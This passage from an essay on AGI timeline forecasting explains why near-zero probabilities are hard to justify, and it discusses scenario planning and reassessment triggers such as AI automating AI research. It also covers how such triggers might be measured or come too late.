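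A near-zero forecast requires confidence both that current methods will fall short and that no breakthrough will come in time. A forecaster could get below 1% by giving current methods a 0.5% chance of being enough and a breakthrough a 0.5% chance of coming in time. Someone who is almost certain that language models won't lead to general intelligence still has to allow for the chance that researchers will find another approach. If current methods have no chance and a breakthrough has a 15% chance, the total is still 15%.

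A proof that covered every possible method could justify high confidence that artificial general intelligence won't arrive by a given date, but the arguments so far don't amount to one. A list of unsolved problems gives some support for a low probability, though people have solved problems on earlier lists sooner than most experts expected.

### Planning without a date

Governments and companies have to make plans whether or not anyone can say when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defense planners do. These planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A plan for AI could similarly cover AGI within three years, AGI in the 2040s, and a long plateau.

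They also recommend basing each decision on the evidence relevant to it. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI can do and whether that creates new dangers. Help for workers can depend on actual job losses, and investment in research should continue whichever timeline is right.

For everything that depends on AGI being far away, they suggest reassessment triggers, which are observable events that would make planners reconsider. They give two examples:

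- AI systems complete software projects that take several weeks, without human help.
- AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

The first trigger needs to specify how often AI must succeed. OpenAI says its system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, yet its agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. Both can be true, because a system that sometimes completes a long task may often fail at a short one. Without a required success rate, a planner could decide that the trigger has been met after one impressive demonstration.

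The second trigger may not be far off. Anthropic reported that its AI led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Patel notes. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which the AI leads the research by mid-2027. But leading work may not be the same as automating it, and the company decides what counts as leading. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to develop standard ways of measuring this, because outsiders would otherwise have to guess from indirect signs.

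A trigger can also come too late. If Kokotajlo is right, there might be only months between the automation of AI research and AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly reviews would be too slow in that case, and that there might be no time to collect evidence before responding. A government that needs two years to hire and train inspectors would have to hire them before AI automates half of AI research, and save the trigger for decisions it can carry out in a few weeks, such as requiring companies to tighten their security.
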